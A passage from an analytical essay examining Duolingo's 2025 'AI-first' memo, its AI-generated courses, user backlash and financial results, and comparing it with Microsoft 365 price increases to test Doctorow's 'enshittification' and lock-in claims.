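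In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, published a memo to staff saying that the company would be "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams could hire more people only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Von Ahn wrote that he preferred "occasional small hits on quality" to moving too slowly.

Two days later the company released 148 new courses, more than doubling the number it offered. Its first 100 courses had taken about 12 years. The new ones mostly taught seven popular languages, such as Spanish and Japanese, to people who spoke languages that Duolingo had served poorly. Staff built one version of a course, then used AI to adapt it for speakers of many other languages. Most of the new courses covered only beginner material.

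Many of these courses, like the synthetic audiobooks that nobody would have paid a person to read, would not have been made without AI. A Korean speaker who couldn't study Italian on Duolingo before has gained something, even if the lessons are mediocre. The case for harm is stronger for established courses, such as Spanish for English speakers, if AI now writes exercises that an experienced contractor would have written better.

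There is little independent evidence on either kind of course. The best-known research on Duolingo's teaching predates the new courses, and much of it comes from the company. Xiangying Jiang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Duolingo, reported in 2021 that people who finished the beginners' material in Spanish or French read and listened about as well as university students after four semesters. Many learners, however, give up long before finishing that material. To find out whether AI lowered quality, researchers would need to assign learners at random to older and newer versions of the same course and test them months later. The number of lessons people complete is a poor substitute, since easy or repetitive exercises can raise it.

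### The backlash and the business

The memo angered many users. Some announced on social media that they were giving up years-long streaks of daily practice. In May 2025 Duolingo removed the posts from its TikTok and Instagram accounts. Von Ahn then wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that the company was still hiring at the same pace. In August he told the New York Times that he had not given enough context and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time staff.

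The clarification's promise covered only employees, but the memo's plan was to stop using contractors for work that AI could do.

Duolingo's quarterly reports show that it went on growing, though more slowly.

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth in a year | Paying subscribers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 46.6 million | 49% | 10.3 million | $231 million |
| April–June 2025 | 47.7 million | 40% | 10.9 million | $252 million |
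| July–September 2025 | 50.5 million | 36% | 11.5 million | $272 million |
| October–December 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% | 12.2 million | $283 million |

In the quarter of the memo, Duolingo gained 1.1 million daily users, compared with 2.7 million in the same quarter of 2024. Von Ahn told investors that the reaction to his remarks about AI had contributed to the slowdown.

Several other things happened at about the same time. In February 2025 Duolingo had pretended to kill its owl mascot. The joke spread widely and brought in a burst of new users, some of whom would have left anyway. The company also began to replace "hearts", which free users lost when they made mistakes, with "energy", which they used up even when they answered correctly. Many free users hated the change, which had nothing to do with AI-written lessons. Growth rates also usually fall as a company gets bigger.

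Investors at first seemed untroubled by the backlash. Duolingo's shares passed $500 in May 2025, weeks after the memo, but had lost more than three-quarters of that value by the end of February 2026. The largest falls followed the company's forecasts. In November it said it would put attracting users ahead of raising revenue in the short term, and in February it predicted that revenue would grow much more slowly in 2026. Investors also worried that people would practise languages with general AI tools instead. Google added language practice to its Translate app in August 2025.

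AI added to Duolingo's costs, though it may have saved the company money on contractors. In early 2025, Duolingo blamed the cost of its AI features, such as spoken conversations with a character, for a fall of about two percentage points in its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service).

### Who bore the cost

Microsoft's subscribers paid more, and most of them stayed. For the quarter to September 2025, the company reported 26% more revenue from consumer subscriptions to Microsoft 365 than a year earlier, and 7% more subscribers. Revenue per subscriber therefore rose by about 18%, although some subscribers had not yet renewed at the new price.

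Duolingo's learners could leave the same day. They would keep what they had learned and lose only a streak, their ranking among friends and perhaps the rest of a prepaid year. The company responded to their anger within weeks, and half a year later it told investors that it would give up some revenue to attract more learners. Both decisions fit the prediction that a company treats people better when they can leave, although a company worried about slowing growth might have done the same without the memo.

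The contractors got no such protection. Some learners left in protest on their behalf, which is the alliance between customers and workers that Doctorow hopes for. Von Ahn responded with a public explanation that did not promise contractors any work.

Comparing Microsoft 365 with Duolingo is a weak test of lock-in, because Microsoft raised a price and Duolingo cut a cost. Game Pass is a closer match for Microsoft 365. Microsoft raised the price of Game Pass by 50%, not much more than it raised the price of Microsoft 365 in Australia when it added Copilot, and the two increases came within a year of each other. It lost millions of Game Pass subscribers, who only rented games, but kept the Microsoft 365 customers who stored their work with it. People also need a word processor more than a new game, so some of the difference would remain even if switching took no effort.

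### Software with only one side

Neither case passes the first of the five tests. The Copilot price increase involved only Microsoft and its own customers, although Microsoft also runs a marketplace where other companies offer add-ins for its software. Duolingo's contractors sold their work to Duolingo, which used it to make a product. They did not use the app to reach learners themselves, as musicians use Spotify to reach listeners, although Duolingo does sell adverts to other companies that want to reach its free users.

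A company without business customers skips Doctorow's second stage and has only its users to exploit in the third. Doctorow still applies "enshittification" to products with only one group of customers, such as printers that reject other companies' ink.

A narrower claim can cover them: a company selling directly to people who can't easily leave will raise the price or lower the quality once they depend on it. This keeps the second and fourth tests and drops the ones about two groups and about suppliers. It doesn't apply to Duolingo, because its learners can leave. A company that gave its locked-in customers good terms for decades would still count against the claim.

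The narrower claim doesn't depend on AI either. The CMA is investigating whether Adobe, which makes Photoshop, used early termination fees to bind customers unfairly, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*. These fees are a switching cost that the company sets itself. Many Adobe customers are designers and photographers, so creative workers would be the people who can't leave.

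The narrower claim resembles Farrell and Klemperer's "bargains followed by ripoffs", so an early bargain may make up for the later increase. Australians who paid A$109 for years while Microsoft improved the software may have gained overall. Subscribers who joined shortly before the increase did not gain, and if they never heard of Classic, they couldn't have known they had a choice.
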